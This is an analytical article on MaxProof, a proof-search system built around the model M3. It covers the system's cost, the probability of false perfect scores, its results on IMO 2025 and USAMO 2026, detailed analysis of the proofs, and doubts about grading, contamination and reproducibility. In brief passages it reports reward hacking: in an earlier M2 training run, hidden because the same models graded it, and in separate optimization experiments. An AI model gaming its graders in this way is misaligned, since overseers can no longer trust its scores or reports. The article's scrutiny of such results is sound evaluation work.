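Chen and colleagues don't claim that this rule ensures a variety of ideas. Two proofs with the same argument can both become parents if they begin differently, and two geometry proofs that set up the same coordinates may count as duplicates even if their arguments then differ.

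The algorithm can choose the same parent in more than one round. If a proof scores 6 and all its revisions score lower, the proof will probably be a parent again in the next round. This is useful when the revisions failed through bad luck, but wasteful when the proof's approach can't work.

### Two kinds of revision

For a PATCH, M3 gets the problem, the proof and the critique, and has to correct the listed errors without changing the rest. For a REWRITE, it has to look for a different approach.

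Two failed proofs from the M2 run show why the search needs both PATCH and REWRITE. The proof about unlucky numbers mainly lacked a few lines of algebra, so a PATCH could fix it. The attempt at the coin problem had no workable way to reach the target, so it needed a REWRITE.

The system always makes both kinds of revision because it doesn't try to predict which one a parent needs. Chen and colleagues explain in the company's account that a search with only PATCH could keep polishing a proof that takes the wrong approach, while a search with only REWRITE could spoil a proof that is almost right.

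PATCH resembles earlier work on self-refinement that Chen and colleagues cite, such as *Self-Refine* (2023), in which Madaan and colleagues had a language model write an answer, criticise it and then revise it. M3's repair training always included a critique, so it matches PATCH better than REWRITE, which doesn't receive the critique in the published algorithm. The REWRITE prompt includes an instruction to treat the proof's flaws as evidence that its approach won't work, but doesn't list the flaws.

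### Learning from the other attempts

Chen and colleagues say that M3 also receives the summaries of the other proofs for both kinds of revision, although the PATCH prompt they print doesn't include a field for them. By the start of the tenth round, the archive holds 104 proofs. Processing all of them in full would take a lot of computation, but a hundred one-sentence summaries total only a few thousand tokens. With the summaries, M3 can use an idea from another attempt or avoid an approach that has already failed several times.

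The summaries can also spread a verifier's mistakes to later attempts. If M3 repeated the independent judge's false objection that 9 is not unlucky, the summary might list "wrongly includes 9" as the main fault, and those attempts might then wrongly leave 9 out.

### The comparison with evolution

Chen and colleagues describe the search in terms of evolution. The archive is the population, and the verifier's score measures fitness. Choosing parents is selection, and revising them is mutation. The summaries correspond to crossover, in which offspring combine features of several parents. The analogy explains why the system keeps many proofs instead of working on a single one from the start.

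The comparison to biological evolution has limits. Biological mutations are random, while PATCH starts from a list of errors. No proof is eliminated, because the archive keeps even the worst ones for the final selection. Ten generations of eight offspring each are also very few for an evolutionary search.

The analogy doesn't show that this is the best way to use a fixed number of model calls. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) presents an alternative as simpler and better than both repeated sampling and evolution. The experiments gave each method the same number of calls on three kinds of mathematical optimization problem. A program can score every answer to those problems, so the result may not carry over to proofs, where the scores are unreliable. Even on the optimization problems, the researchers had to strengthen the scoring programs after they saw reward hacking.

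### How much work one problem takes

The following table counts the model calls in a search that runs for all ten rounds:

| Task | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Writing 32 first proofs and 80 revisions | 112 |
| Checking each proof four times | 448 |
| Summarising each proof | 112 |
| Voting three times in each of three knockout matches | 9 |
| Total | 681 |

Checking accounts for about two-thirds of the calls. A search that finds two perfect proofs in the first batch needs only about 200 calls, and each round adds 48.

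Many of these calls can run at the same time, because the 32 first proofs don't depend on one another, and neither do the eight revisions in a round. But M3 must write a proof before checking it, and finish the checks before choosing new parents. A full search has 35 stages that must run one after another, with three for the first batch, three for each round and two for the knockout.

Chen and colleagues don't report how many tokens the searches used, how long they took or what they cost. If all 681 calls reached the limit of 256,000 tokens per output, M3 would write about 174 million tokens per problem. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares AI models, lists M3's price at these lengths as $1.20 per million output tokens. The output would therefore cost at most about $210 per problem, or $2,500 for the twelve olympiad problems, plus a small charge for the text M3 reads.

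The actual number of tokens was probably much lower, since a one-sentence summary shouldn't need anywhere near 256,000 tokens and several searches stopped early. But the maximum is still high for a single problem. For comparison, Artificial Analysis reports that M3 wrote about 91 million tokens to complete the many benchmarks in its Intelligence Index.

### Waiting for a second perfect score

On a problem that M3 can't solve, every proof in the archive is wrong, and any perfect score is a mistake. Suppose a wrong proof passes one check 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, it passes all four with probability

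0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%

That is rare for one proof, but a full search produces 112 of them. The chance of at least one false perfect score is

1 − 0.9984¹¹² ≈ 16%

To find the chance of at least two, subtract the chance of exactly one:

1 − 0.9984¹¹² − 112 × 0.0016 × 0.9984¹¹¹ ≈ 1.4%

If the search stopped at the first perfect score, it would end with a wrong proof for about one in six unsolvable problems. Requiring two perfect scores cuts this to about one in 70.

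In practice the rule is weaker than this, because four checks by the same model miss the same kinds of flaw. Suppose 2% of wrong proofs contain a flaw that M3 never detects, and the other wrong proofs pass just often enough to keep the overall pass rate for a single check at 20%. The chance that at least one of 112 wrong proofs gets a perfect score then rises to about 91%, and the chance that at least two do rises to about 69%.

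The calculation also treats false perfect scores as independent of each other, but two proofs can share a flaw. Proofs with perfect scores don't become parents, so the second can't be a direct revision of the first. Both can still be revisions of the same parent, made in the same round or several rounds apart. If that parent contains an error that M3 doesn't detect, PATCH will probably leave it in both. One-sentence summaries can also pass a mistaken idea from one line of proofs to another. If every false perfect score came with a second one that shared its flaw, the chance of two would be as high as the chance of one.

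Chen and colleagues justify the rule by saying that two "independently generated or refined" candidates are less likely to both be false positives than one candidate is. That is true unless the errors always coincide, but the size of the benefit depends on how independent the two proofs are. The system could require the two perfect proofs to descend from different members of the first batch, but the published algorithm does not.

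The rule also delays some correct answers. If M3 has rated only one proof perfect, the search continues until M3 rates a second one perfect or ten rounds are complete. The extra rounds use more computation, but the first proof stays in the archive and can still win the knockout.

### The knockout

The verifier's scores often can't separate the best proofs, especially when several have full marks. For the final choice, M3 therefore reads two proofs together and votes for the more correct one, without scoring either. It compares the four finalists this way in two semi-finals and a final.

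Three votes make each match more reliable if their errors are independent. Suppose one proof is better than the other three finalists and M3 prefers it in 70% of votes. It then wins a best-of-three match with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

The proof must win two such matches to win the knockout, which happens about 61% of the time. With one vote per match, it would win the knockout 49% of the time, and random choice would pick it 25% of the time. If M3 voted for it 90% of the time, it would win the knockout about 94% of the time.

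Extra votes don't correct a consistent preference for the wrong thing, such as a neater layout. On Problem 2 of the 2026 USAMO, the knockout selected a much weaker proof than the best one in the archive.

The two published accounts differ on which proofs enter the knockout. In the paper, the four fittest proofs always enter. According to the company's blog post, only proofs with perfect scores enter when the search has stopped early. Under the paper's rule, a proof with an acknowledged gap can compete against two proofs with perfect scores and win, which may be useful if those scores are wrong but harmful otherwise.

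Earlier work supports using scores to choose the finalists and comparisons to choose the winner. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* tested judges that assess one solution at a time and a method called GenSelect, which compares solutions. Combining the two was the most effective way to verify and select solutions.

### One problem from the first proofs to the last

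On Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, none of the first 32 proofs scored more than 1 out of 7. The best score rose to 5 in the first round and stayed there for two more. It reached 7 in the fourth round, and the system submitted a proof from the seventh.

In this problem, *n* different lines must together cover a triangular array of points with *n* points along each side, where *n* is at least 3. A line is sunny if it is not parallel to any side. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

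The answer is 0, 1 or 3, whatever the value of *n*. M3's submitted proof gives examples for each of these numbers, then rules out all others by induction, reducing each case to a smaller one.

With ten points along each side, for example, the triangle has 27 points on its boundary. A line that doesn't run along a side meets the boundary at most twice, so ten such lines cover at most 20 of the 27 points. So at least one of the ten lines must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves nine lines that cover a triangle with nine points along each side. The removed line isn't sunny, so the number of sunny lines stays the same.

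The same step works for nine points, then eight, and so on. In general, the boundary has 3*n* − 3 points, and *n* lines that don't run along a side cover at most 2*n* of them, which is too few when *n* is greater than 3. When *n* is 3, both numbers are 6 and the argument fails, so M3 needed its long case analysis for the six-point triangle.

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to PATCH revisions that expanded a "hand-waved induction step". They don't print the earlier versions, so it isn't clear what was missing. For example, a proof might have the right idea, to remove a line along a side and repeat, but not explain why there must be such a line. PATCH suits a gap like that because a critique can identify it and a few sentences can fill it.

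The order of events also fits the two-perfect-proofs rule. If the reported scores are the ones M3 gave during the search, the search had only one perfect proof after the fourth round, since a second would have stopped it. The submitted proof is number 80 in the archive. Counting from 0, with 32 initial proofs and eight more per round, number 80 is the first new proof of the seventh round. It was probably the second perfect proof, in which case the search stopped after 88 proofs and about 530 model calls. Stopping at the first perfect score would have taken three fewer rounds, or 144 fewer calls.

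This reconstruction is uncertain because Chen and colleagues don't say when the search on this problem stopped, and their records of the searches are sometimes inconsistent. For example, they report that the search on Problem 6 of the 2026 USAMO stopped at round 4 but label the submitted proof as coming from round 7.

The submitted proof of the sunny-lines problem contains the false statement about which three points lie in a line. If M3 gave this proof a perfect score, each of the four checks either missed the mistake or treated it as too minor to list.

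## How well did it score, and where did the extra points come from?

According to Chen and colleagues, the full search raised M3's score from 27 to 35 on the 2025 IMO and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 USAMO. On the USAMO, the best of the first 32 proofs already added up to 36, so the later rounds added nothing to the final score. On the IMO, the first 32 proofs were much weaker, and most of the improvement came from repair.

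### M3 without the search

Chen and colleagues tested M3 by itself on two sets of olympiad-style problems: IMOProofBench, which requires proofs, and IMOAnswerBench, which requires only final answers. The June 2026 comparison also includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

| Model | IMOProofBench | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.85 | 90.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.71 | 90.00 |
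| M3 | 67.40 | 81.56 |
| Opus 4.7 | 65.85 | 79.90 |

M3 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on both final answers and proofs. It trailed the two leaders by about nine points on answers, and GPT-5.5 by more than 23 points on proofs. Three of the four models scored about 14 points lower on proofs than on answers, while GPT-5.5 did equally well on both. The two sets contain different problems, so the size of the drop means little by itself. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost level on answers and 15 points apart on proofs, so a model's answer score is a poor guide to how well it writes proofs.

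M3's one-shot contest scores were 64% and 62% of the available marks, close to its result on IMOProofBench. The search raised them to 83% and 86%.

### The twelve problems

For each problem, Chen and colleagues report the best score in the archive after every round. This table shows the best score among the first 32 proofs, the best at the end of the search, and the score of the proof the system submitted.

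| Problem | Best of the first 32 | Best at the end | Submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| IMO 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| IMO 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| IMO 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| IMO 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| IMO 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **IMO total** | **24** | **35** | **35** |
| USAMO 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| USAMO 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| USAMO 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| USAMO 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| USAMO 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| USAMO 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
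| **USAMO total** | **36** | **40** | **36** |

The MaxProof paper reports the one-shot scores only as totals, so we can't tell which problems a single attempt failed on. But we can still use the totals to split each gain into three parts: the effect of writing 32 proofs instead of one, the effect of repair, and the loss from submitting a proof that wasn't the best available.

| | IMO 2025 | USAMO 2026 |
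|---|---|---|
| One proof per problem | 27 | 26 |
| Sampling 32 proofs | −3 | +10 |
| Repair | +11 | +4 |
| Selection | 0 | −4 |
| Submitted | 35 | 36 |

The gain from sampling on the USAMO depends on Problem 6. According to a note in the paper's appendix, the first perfect proof of that problem appeared in round 4, which contradicts the round-by-round scores. If the note is right, the first 32 proofs total less than 36 points and some of the gain came from repair.

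### What the first 32 proofs were worth

In the USAMO figures, the best of the first 32 proofs for each problem total exactly 10 points more than the one-shot score. These figures don't support Chen and colleagues' argument in the paper that 32 independent proofs per problem would raise a contest score by "far less than 10 points" on average. In the company's blog post, however, they name the first batch of proofs as one of two main sources of the gains and point out that it already contained perfect proofs of some problems.

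The gain from sampling can be large. Suppose M3 scores 7 points on a problem one time in four and 0 otherwise. A single attempt then averages 1.75 points, while the best of 32 attempts almost always scores 7. Sampling adds about 5.25 points on that problem, and two such problems would add more than 10.

The 36-point score assumes that the system picks the best of the 32 proofs every time, which sampling alone can't guarantee, as Chen and colleagues say. The knockout can't guarantee it either, but they could have run it on the first batch alone and graded the winners. That would have shown how many points the later rounds added, using a fraction of the computation of a full search. They don't report this test. On Problems 1, 4 and 5 of the USAMO, the submitted proofs came from the first batch, so the system found a perfect proof for each without any repair.

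The proof of Problem 4 was the first in the archive. In this problem, a positive whole number is "solitary" if every way of writing it as a sum of two non-negative whole numbers uses at least one number containing the digit 1. The task is to count the solitary numbers below 10^2026. The only ones below 100 are 1, 19 and 21.

M3 worked through the addition from right to left and tried to avoid the digit 1 in both numbers. After each digit, it recorded whether the addition could leave a carry, could leave no carry, or could do either. Once both are possible, they remain possible whatever digits follow, and the number can't be solitary. The numbers that never reach this point consist of some 2s and 0s, then a single 1, then some 9s, where any of these groups except the 1 may be missing. There are 2^2026 − 1 of them. Evan Chen (2026), in *USAMO 2026 Solution Notes*, reaches the same answer. (Evan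 Chen publishes solutions to olympiad problems and is not one of the MaxProof authors.)

### A first batch that did worse than a single attempt

The best of the first 32 proofs total 24 on the IMO, three points below the one-shot score. This is odd, because the best of 32 attempts should do at least as well as a typical single attempt. Chen and colleagues don't explain it.

Luck is a possible but not very likely explanation. If the single attempt and the 32 others come from the same process, the single one has at most a 1 in 33 chance of beating all the others on a given problem. To reach 27, M3 had to do this on at least one of the six problems, which has at most an 18% chance of happening. It also had to do nearly as well as the best of the 32 on the rest. For example, it could have scored 7 on Problem 1, where the best of the 32 scored 1, and finished only three points behind the best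 scores on the other five problems combined.

The two scores may also come from different conditions. In the benchmark tests without search, M3 could write up to 512,000 tokens per answer, twice the limit in the search. If the one-shot contest runs used the longer limit, they had an advantage. It may also be that M3's own strict checks produced the scores for the first batch, while the outside judges graded the one-shot proofs. In either case, the −3 for sampling would not be a like-for-like comparison, so the total gain of 8 points on the IMO is more reliable than its split between sampling and repair.

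### What repair added

On the IMO, most of the improvement from repair came in the first round, when better proofs of Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 raised the total for the best proofs from 24 to 32. The total reached 34 in round 4 and 35 in round 9. On the USAMO, nothing changed until round 8, when a much better proof of Problem 2 appeared.

According to Chen and colleagues, PATCH revisions drove the gain of nine points across IMO Problems 1, 3 and 5. REWRITE added the last point on IMO Problem 4 and the four points gained on USAMO Problem 2, both after many rounds without progress.

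The patch on IMO Problem 3 completed what Chen and colleagues call a "Dirichlet-style argument". The problem is about functions *f* from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers for which *f*(*a*) always divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*). The task is to find the smallest constant *c* for which *f*(*n*) is never more than *cn*, and the answer is 4.

In the submitted proof, M3 first shows that if *f*(*p*) is greater than 1 for some prime *p*, then *f*(*b*) and *b* leave the same remainder on division by *p*, for every *b*. Suppose that *p* is odd. Dirichlet's theorem guarantees infinitely many primes *q* that leave a remainder of 2 on division by *p*. For each of them, *f*(*q*) also leaves a remainder of 2, so *f*(*q*) is greater than 1. The first step then applies to every such *q*, so *f*(*b*) − *b* is divisible by all of them. Only zero is divisible by infinitely many primes, so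 *f*(*b*) = *b* for every *b*.

Any other function must therefore equal 1 at every odd prime, which restricts it enough for M3 to finish the problem. Chen and colleagues don't print the unpatched proof, but an argument like this is easy to leave incomplete. It needs a theorem that supplies infinitely many suitable primes.

Some of the improvement credited to repair may come from the extra attempts. Each round adds eight proofs, and eight proofs written from scratch would also sometimes beat the best of the first 32. The chance is at most 8 in 40, or 20%, per problem, so twelve problems would yield at most 2.4 improvements on average. The first round yielded four, which suggests that repair helps, but the numbers are small. The comparison is even less clear over a full search, because 80 fresh proofs would have up to a 71% chance of beating the best of the first 32. A better test would have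 M3 write 112 proofs from scratch and compare the best of them with the best from the search.

### Two problems that repair could not finish

On Problem 3 of the USAMO, a geometry problem, the best score started at 6 and never rose, because one of the two judges wanted more justification for one step. The submitted proof is a long coordinate calculation with two slips in its last part. M3 writes −1 in one expansion where the correct term is −1/2, and it drops a factor of 2 when combining its identities. Both times, the next line is correct again. Chen and colleagues don't say which step the judge objected to.

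M3 failed Problem 6 of the IMO completely. The task is to place rectangular tiles of any size on a 2025 by 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. M3 answered 4048. Evan Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, gives the correct answer as 2112, which is 2025 + 2√2025 − 3.

M3 began by moving the uncovered squares. There is one in each row and one in each column, so reordering the rows can place them all on the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. M3 claimed that this affects neither "the existence of a tiling nor the number of tiles", and then considered only the diagonal arrangement.

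The rest of its argument is sound. When the uncovered squares lie on the diagonal of an *n* × *n* grid, every row except the last has a square immediately to the right of its uncovered square. A tile containing two of these *n* − 1 squares would also cover a diagonal square, which isn't allowed, so each needs its own tile. The squares immediately below the diagonal likewise need *n* − 1 tiles, and no tile can lie on both sides of the diagonal. The diagonal arrangement therefore needs at least 2*n* − 2 tiles, and M3 correctly gives a tiling with that many. For *n* = 2025, this is 4048.

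The first step is wrong because reordering the rows can break a tile into pieces. A grid of 4 by 4 is enough to show it. In the following picture, dots are uncovered squares and each letter is one tile:

```
A  .  B  B
A  C  C  .
.  C  C  D
E  E  .  D
```

Every row and every column has exactly one dot, and there are five tiles, but M3's formula requires six. To put the dots on the diagonal, the rows must be in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. Rows 2 and 3 are then at opposite ends of the grid, so the square tile in the middle splits in two. Tiles A and D also split.

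Testing M3's formula, 2*n* − 2, on 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 grids would not have exposed the mistake. Evan Chen gives the general answer as *n* + 2√*n* − 3, rounded up to a whole number, which agrees with M3's formula at those sizes. M3's formula first fails at 4 by 4, and at 2025 it gives nearly twice the right number.

Chen and colleagues attribute this failure to the limits of the base model, not to the search. No proof earned a point in any round, which supports their explanation. M3 apparently never found a workable approach, even in its REWRITE revisions. A critique that identified the false step would still have left most of the work undone, because the correct solution needs a cleverer arrangement of tiles and a proof that no arrangement does better.

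### The better proof that lost

The system lost points in selection on only one problem, Problem 2 of the USAMO, where it submitted a proof worth 2 points although its archive held one worth 6.

A player called Annie has a row of numbers, each a power of 2. On each turn she replaces two neighbouring numbers with a power of 2 that is larger than both, until one number is left. She wins if this last number is less than four times the sum of the original row. Can she always win?

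M3's submitted proof gives the correct answer, which is yes. In its strategy, Annie chooses a neighbouring pair whose larger number is as small as possible and replaces the pair with twice that number. If several pairs tie, she may choose any of them. The next step in the proof is the claim that the sum of the row never exceeds a limit *L*, which is twice the smallest power of 2 that is at least as large as the original sum. Since *L* is always less than four times the original sum, Annie would win.

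To prove the claim, M3 considers a turn on which Annie merges 2^*a* with a number 2^*b* that is at least as large. The merged number is 2 × 2^*b*, so the sum *T* of the row grows by 2^*b* − 2^*a*. If this takes the sum above *L*, then

2^*b* − 2^*a* > *L* − *T*

The row contains both numbers, so *T* is at least 2^*a* + 2^*b*, and therefore

*L* − *T* ≤ *L* − 2^*a* − 2^*b*

M3 combines these two lines to get 2^*b* − 2^*a* is greater than *L* − 2^*a* − 2^*b*, which doesn't follow from them. For example, 5 is greater than 3 and 3 is at most 10, but 5 is not greater than 10. The rest of the proof depends on this step.

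The claim itself is also false. Take the row 1, 8, 1, 4, 1, with a sum of 15. Annie has to finish below 60, and *L* is 32. M3's strategy allows these moves:

| Row | Sum |
|---|---|
| 1, 8, 1, 4, 1 | 15 |
| 1, 8, 1, 8 | 18 |
| 1, 16, 8 | 25 |
| 32, 8 | 40 |
| 64 | 64 |

The sum passes 32 on the third turn, and Annie ends with 64 and loses. All the pairs tie in the second row, and she merges the middle two numbers. If she had merged the last two, she would have reached 32 and won with the same strategy. So the strategy can fail, at least when she breaks ties badly, although M3 had written that any choice would work.

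In a short correct proof, Annie places the numbers in order along a line, starting from 0. She gives each number 2^*a* a stretch of length 2^*a* that begins at the next free multiple of 2^*a*. The gap before each stretch is shorter than the stretch, so all the stretches fit within twice the original sum. The smallest power of 2 that covers them is then less than four times the sum. Annie cuts that length in half, merges everything in the left half into one number and everything in the right half into another, then merges the two. She merges the numbers within each half in the same way. The number for any section never needs to be larger than the section's length, so the last number is less than four times the original sum. In the example, the stretches end at 25, the covering power of 2 is 32, and Annie finishes with 32.

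Chen and colleagues say that the knockout chose the weaker proof because M3 preferred its style. This looks like the bias towards style described in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. The weaker proof has a clear strategy, a quantity that supposedly stays under control, an induction with a base case, and a correct boxed answer. Its faulty step is a single line of algebra between correct ones and is easy to miss.

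They also describe the case as a known weakness of the knockout when the verifier's scores are close together, but 6 and 2 are not close. If M3 gave these scores during the search, the knockout chose the proof that M3 had rated much lower. Submitting the proof with the highest score would then have earned four more points, and the knockout could be kept for near ties. If the outside judges gave the scores, M3's own checks probably rated the two proofs about equally, and its verifier is as much at fault as the comparison.

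As remedies, Chen and colleagues plan to try different instructions for comparing proofs and a knockout with more finalists. More finalists would help if the better proof had missed the top four, but would hurt if it was already among them, because it would have to win more matches. A proof that M3 prefers in 70% of votes wins a knockout of four about 61% of the time, but a knockout of eight only about 48%.

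## How far can the reported scores be trusted?

Chen and colleagues print all twelve submitted proofs in full, so readers can check the marks. They don't print the proofs behind the one-shot totals of 27 and 26. The final scores of 35 and 36 therefore have better support than the gains of 8 and 10 points, which depend on both sets of proofs.

### Who marked the proofs

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each mark the proofs, and the lower mark counts. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, attributes this procedure to MathArena, a project that tests language models on recent mathematics contests. Taking the lower mark can only reduce the total, as it did by one point on USAMO Problem 3.

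The procedure closely resembles the grading in M3's training, which also used two frontier models and kept the lowest score. In the company's account, Chen and colleagues describe the training judges only as "the latest frontier models". If the same models marked the contests, M3 had been trained to satisfy the models that graded it. The M2 run had this weakness, which hid the reward hacking. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* showed that a judge's performance also depends on the wording of its instructions, and the MaxProof paper doesn't include the instructions or marking schemes for the contests.

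The main safeguard is an expert review of the twelve proofs, which found that every proof given full marks was complete and correct. Chen and colleagues don't say who the experts were, how many took part or whether they saw the AI models' marks before reviewing the proofs. Elsewhere in the paper, "expert judge" means an AI model, so it isn't certain that the reviewers were people, though their complaint that some proofs miss the essential structure of the problem sounds like one a mathematician would make.

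The printed proofs support the review. All nine proofs that received full marks work when checked line by line, apart from small blemishes. For example, in the long coordinate calculation for IMO Problem 2, M3 breaks off mid-formula, writes "Actually from the relation", then starts again and gives the correct formula.

The proof of IMO Problem 1 has a small gap as well as the false statement about three points in a line. The six-point case relies on the one line that isn't sunny passing through at least one of the points, but M3's proof doesn't rule out that the line misses all six. If it missed them, the two sunny lines would have to cover all six points, which is impossible because each covers at most two. Adding that one sentence would close the gap.

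### The gold-medal lines

M3 scored 35 on the 2025 IMO problems, exactly the minimum for a gold medal, although the paper's abstract describes both totals as "exceeding the human gold-medal threshold". Contestants with 35 points won gold, so M3's score is still comparable to a human gold medallist's. However, the contest's coordinators never marked its proofs. If they had deducted one point for the gap in Problem 1, M3 would have missed gold.

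The USAMO has no fixed gold-medal score. According to MAA's *2025 USAMO Awardees* (2025), at least about 6% of competitors receive gold. In a field of 300, that would be at least 18 people, and the lowest score among them would be the threshold. The list doesn't include the winners' scores.

Chen and colleagues don't give the 2026 threshold or a source for it. Their claim is plausible, since 36 is only six points short of a perfect score. The total is a little uncertain because it includes two points for a proof of Problem 2 whose strategy can fail. A marker who gave that proof no points would give a total of 34.

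### Did the verifier have the answers?

The printed verifier prompt has a slot for a reference solution, but in the published algorithm the verifier receives only the problem and the proof. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they filled the slot during the contest runs.

Solutions to both contests were available, so MiniMax could have given them to the verifier. That would have changed what the scores mean, because the PATCH step uses the verifier's critique to revise the proof. On IMO Problem 6, a verifier with the solution could have written that the correct minimum is 2112 and described the arrangement of tiles that achieves it, and the next version of the proof could have copied both. The verifier's scores also guide the rest of the search.

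A score obtained this way would measure how well M3 can use an answer key, which no contestant has. The one-shot attempts use no verifier, so the key would not help them, and part of the reported gain would come from the key.

M3's failure on Problem 6 suggests that the verifier did not have the solution. The submitted proof comes from the fifth round, after four rounds of critiques and revisions, and still gives the wrong answer, 4048. A verifier with the solution should have noticed this error in the first batch. The PATCH prompt requires M3 to fix every listed error, yet no proof earned a point in any round.

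The slot may also be an innocent leftover from training, when two of the three judges used rubrics based on reference solutions. Chen and colleagues describe the printed prompts as structural outlines, and the outline for PATCH doesn't match the algorithm either. MiniMax could settle the question by publishing the critiques from one search.

### Had M3 seen the problems before?

The IMO took place in July 2025, almost a year before the MaxProof paper came out, and solutions appeared online soon afterwards. The 2026 USAMO was more recent, but its solutions were also online before the paper.

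Chen and colleagues describe filtering the training problems by difficulty, subject and solving technique. None of these filters would exclude a problem because it came from a contest used for testing. The difficulty filter would, if anything, favour hard olympiad problems.

Even a perfect filter at this stage would not cover pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text before it practises on any problems. If MiniMax collected web pages after July 2025, M3's pretraining text may have included discussions of all six IMO problems. M3 could then have learned a key idea without being able to reproduce a solution.

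The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reviewed MiniMax's public summary of M3's training data and graded it C+ and D+. The review covers broad categories such as user data and synthetic data. A summary at that level of detail wouldn't show whether M3's training data included a particular solution.

The results give some evidence against memorisation. The answer to IMO Problem 6 was easy to find online, but M3 still got it wrong. On Problem 1, none of its first 32 proofs scored more than 1 point, which would be surprising if it had memorised a solution. M3's first batch also did much better on the newer contest, but that gap could come from differences in difficulty, so it doesn't rule out some help from pretraining.

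A cleaner test is possible because MiniMax released M3's weights on 11 June 2026, before the 2026 IMO in July. Anyone who runs those weights on the new problems can be sure that M3 hadn't seen the solutions.

### What one run can show

M3 generates text partly at random, so repeating either the single attempts or the searches could give a different total. Chen and colleagues report one total for each setting, with no range.

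Scores could vary widely between attempts. Suppose that, without the search, M3 always solves three of the six problems, solves two others half the time and never solves the last. It would average 28 points, close to the reported one-shot totals, but in a single attempt it would score 21 a quarter of the time, 28 half the time and 35 a quarter of the time. Even without the search, a second attempt would beat the first by at least 7 points about 31% of the time.

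In the same example, the chance of such an improvement on two contests in a row is about 10%. M3 gained on both contests, which is some evidence that the search helps, but two contests are too few to measure precisely how much.

The IMO result could easily have fallen below the gold-medal line, because the best proof of Problem 4 stayed at 6 points until the ninth or tenth of the ten rounds. Without that late improvement, M3 would have scored 34. The USAMO total could just as easily have been 40, with a better choice on Problem 2. Repeating the searches would have shown how often each outcome occurs, and the output for all twelve would have cost at most about $2,500.

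The two settings also use very different amounts of computation, since a one-shot attempt needs one model call per problem and a full search needs 681. With 681 calls, M3 could instead write about 134 proofs from scratch, check each four times and run the same knockout. If that method also scored 35 and 36, the revisions would add nothing to the scores.

Chen and colleagues don't report searches with one component removed, such as PATCH without REWRITE, or revisions without the summaries of other proofs. The knockout would be especially easy to test because it would need no new proofs from M3. The team could take the proof with the highest verifier score from each saved archive and compare its mark with the winner's. They also call the method "model-agnostic", meaning that it should work with other models, but they test only M3.

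In its conclusion, MaxProof describes the project as ongoing work and MiniMax as still "chasing the frontier". It also reports the project's failures openly, including the zero-point proof of IMO Problem 6 and the knockout's poor choice on the USAMO. This openness makes the scores more credible, but it doesn't make up for the missing comparisons.

### Records that disagree

The paper contradicts itself on several details of the searches:

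| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the twelve problems had a perfect proof by round 4? | Nine, in the discussion | Eight, in the round-by-round scores |
| When did IMO Problem 4 first have a perfect proof? | Round 9, in the scores | Round 10, in the notes |
| When did M3 write the submitted proof of IMO Problem 2? | In the first batch, according to the notes | In round 1, according to the proof's label |
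| When did USAMO Problem 6 first have a perfect proof? | In the first batch, according to the scores | In round 4, according to the notes |
| When did the search on USAMO Problem 6 end? | In round 4, according to the notes | In round 7 or later, judging by the proof's label |
| When did the early rise in the best scores happen? | Over the first two rounds, in the discussion | In the first round only, in the scores |

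The labels on the submitted proofs are probably the most reliable of these records. Each label gives a proof's archive number and the round it came from, and the two agree for all twelve proofs. The notes are therefore more likely than the labels to be wrong about IMO Problem 2 and about the end of the search on USAMO Problem 6.

Some of the other disagreements may come from mixing M3's scores with the outside judges' marks. On IMO Problem 3, the records list a perfect proof in round 1, a submitted proof from round 6 that also has full marks, and an early stop at round 9. If M3 had given both proofs full marks, the search would have stopped after round 6. The records make sense if the outside judges gave at least one of those marks and M3's checks were harsher. This could also explain why the first perfect proof of USAMO Problem 6 has two dates.

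None of this changes the totals, because the marks for the submitted proofs add up to 35 and 36. But it makes the paper less reliable on which round or kind of revision produced an improvement.

### Outside tests and reproduction

No outside organisation appears to have published marks for M3's proofs. LLM Stats ranks M3 first on its USAMO and IMO 2025 lists, but M3 is the only model on either. On the USAMO list, the site counts M3's score as self-reported and shows no verified results.

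Artificial Analysis tested M3 independently in June 2026, but not on writing proofs, so the results don't show whether M3 can write a sound one. In a test of professional work, M3 scored about 1670, compared with 1769 for GPT-5.5. In a test of factual knowledge, it tried to answer only 30.9% of the questions, the smallest share among comparable models, and got 15.0% right.

An outside team could repeat the contest runs with the public weights, which MiniMax (2026) offers under its own Community License. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 428 gigabytes, so the model needs several data-centre chips. M3's design reduces the computation needed for long outputs, and MiniMax says that M3 generates text 15 times as fast as M2 when working with a million tokens.

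Chen and colleagues give the search settings and describe the steps in pseudocode, which a programmer would have to turn into a working program. The paper prints prompts for checking and for the two kinds of revision, but leaves out the worked examples and formatting rules that the real prompts included. It doesn't print the prompt for comparing two proofs in the knockout, the step where M3 lost four points on the USAMO. A rewritten prompt might lead to better or worse choices, which would change the total score.

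The outside team could use commercial AI models to mark its proofs, but it would need its own marking schemes, and the companies may replace those models with newer ones. Mathematicians could mark twelve proofs instead, which would also avoid any bias the AI judges share.

Repeating M3's training would be far harder. A team would need the computing power, the problems and rubrics MiniMax collected, and the instructions it gave its training judges.

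## How do other systems decide that a proof is correct?

Outside AI models judged M3's proofs in training, and M3 judged its own during the search. Other teams have used a verifier trained on mathematicians' marks, an existing model given careful instructions, or software that checks a formal proof step by step.

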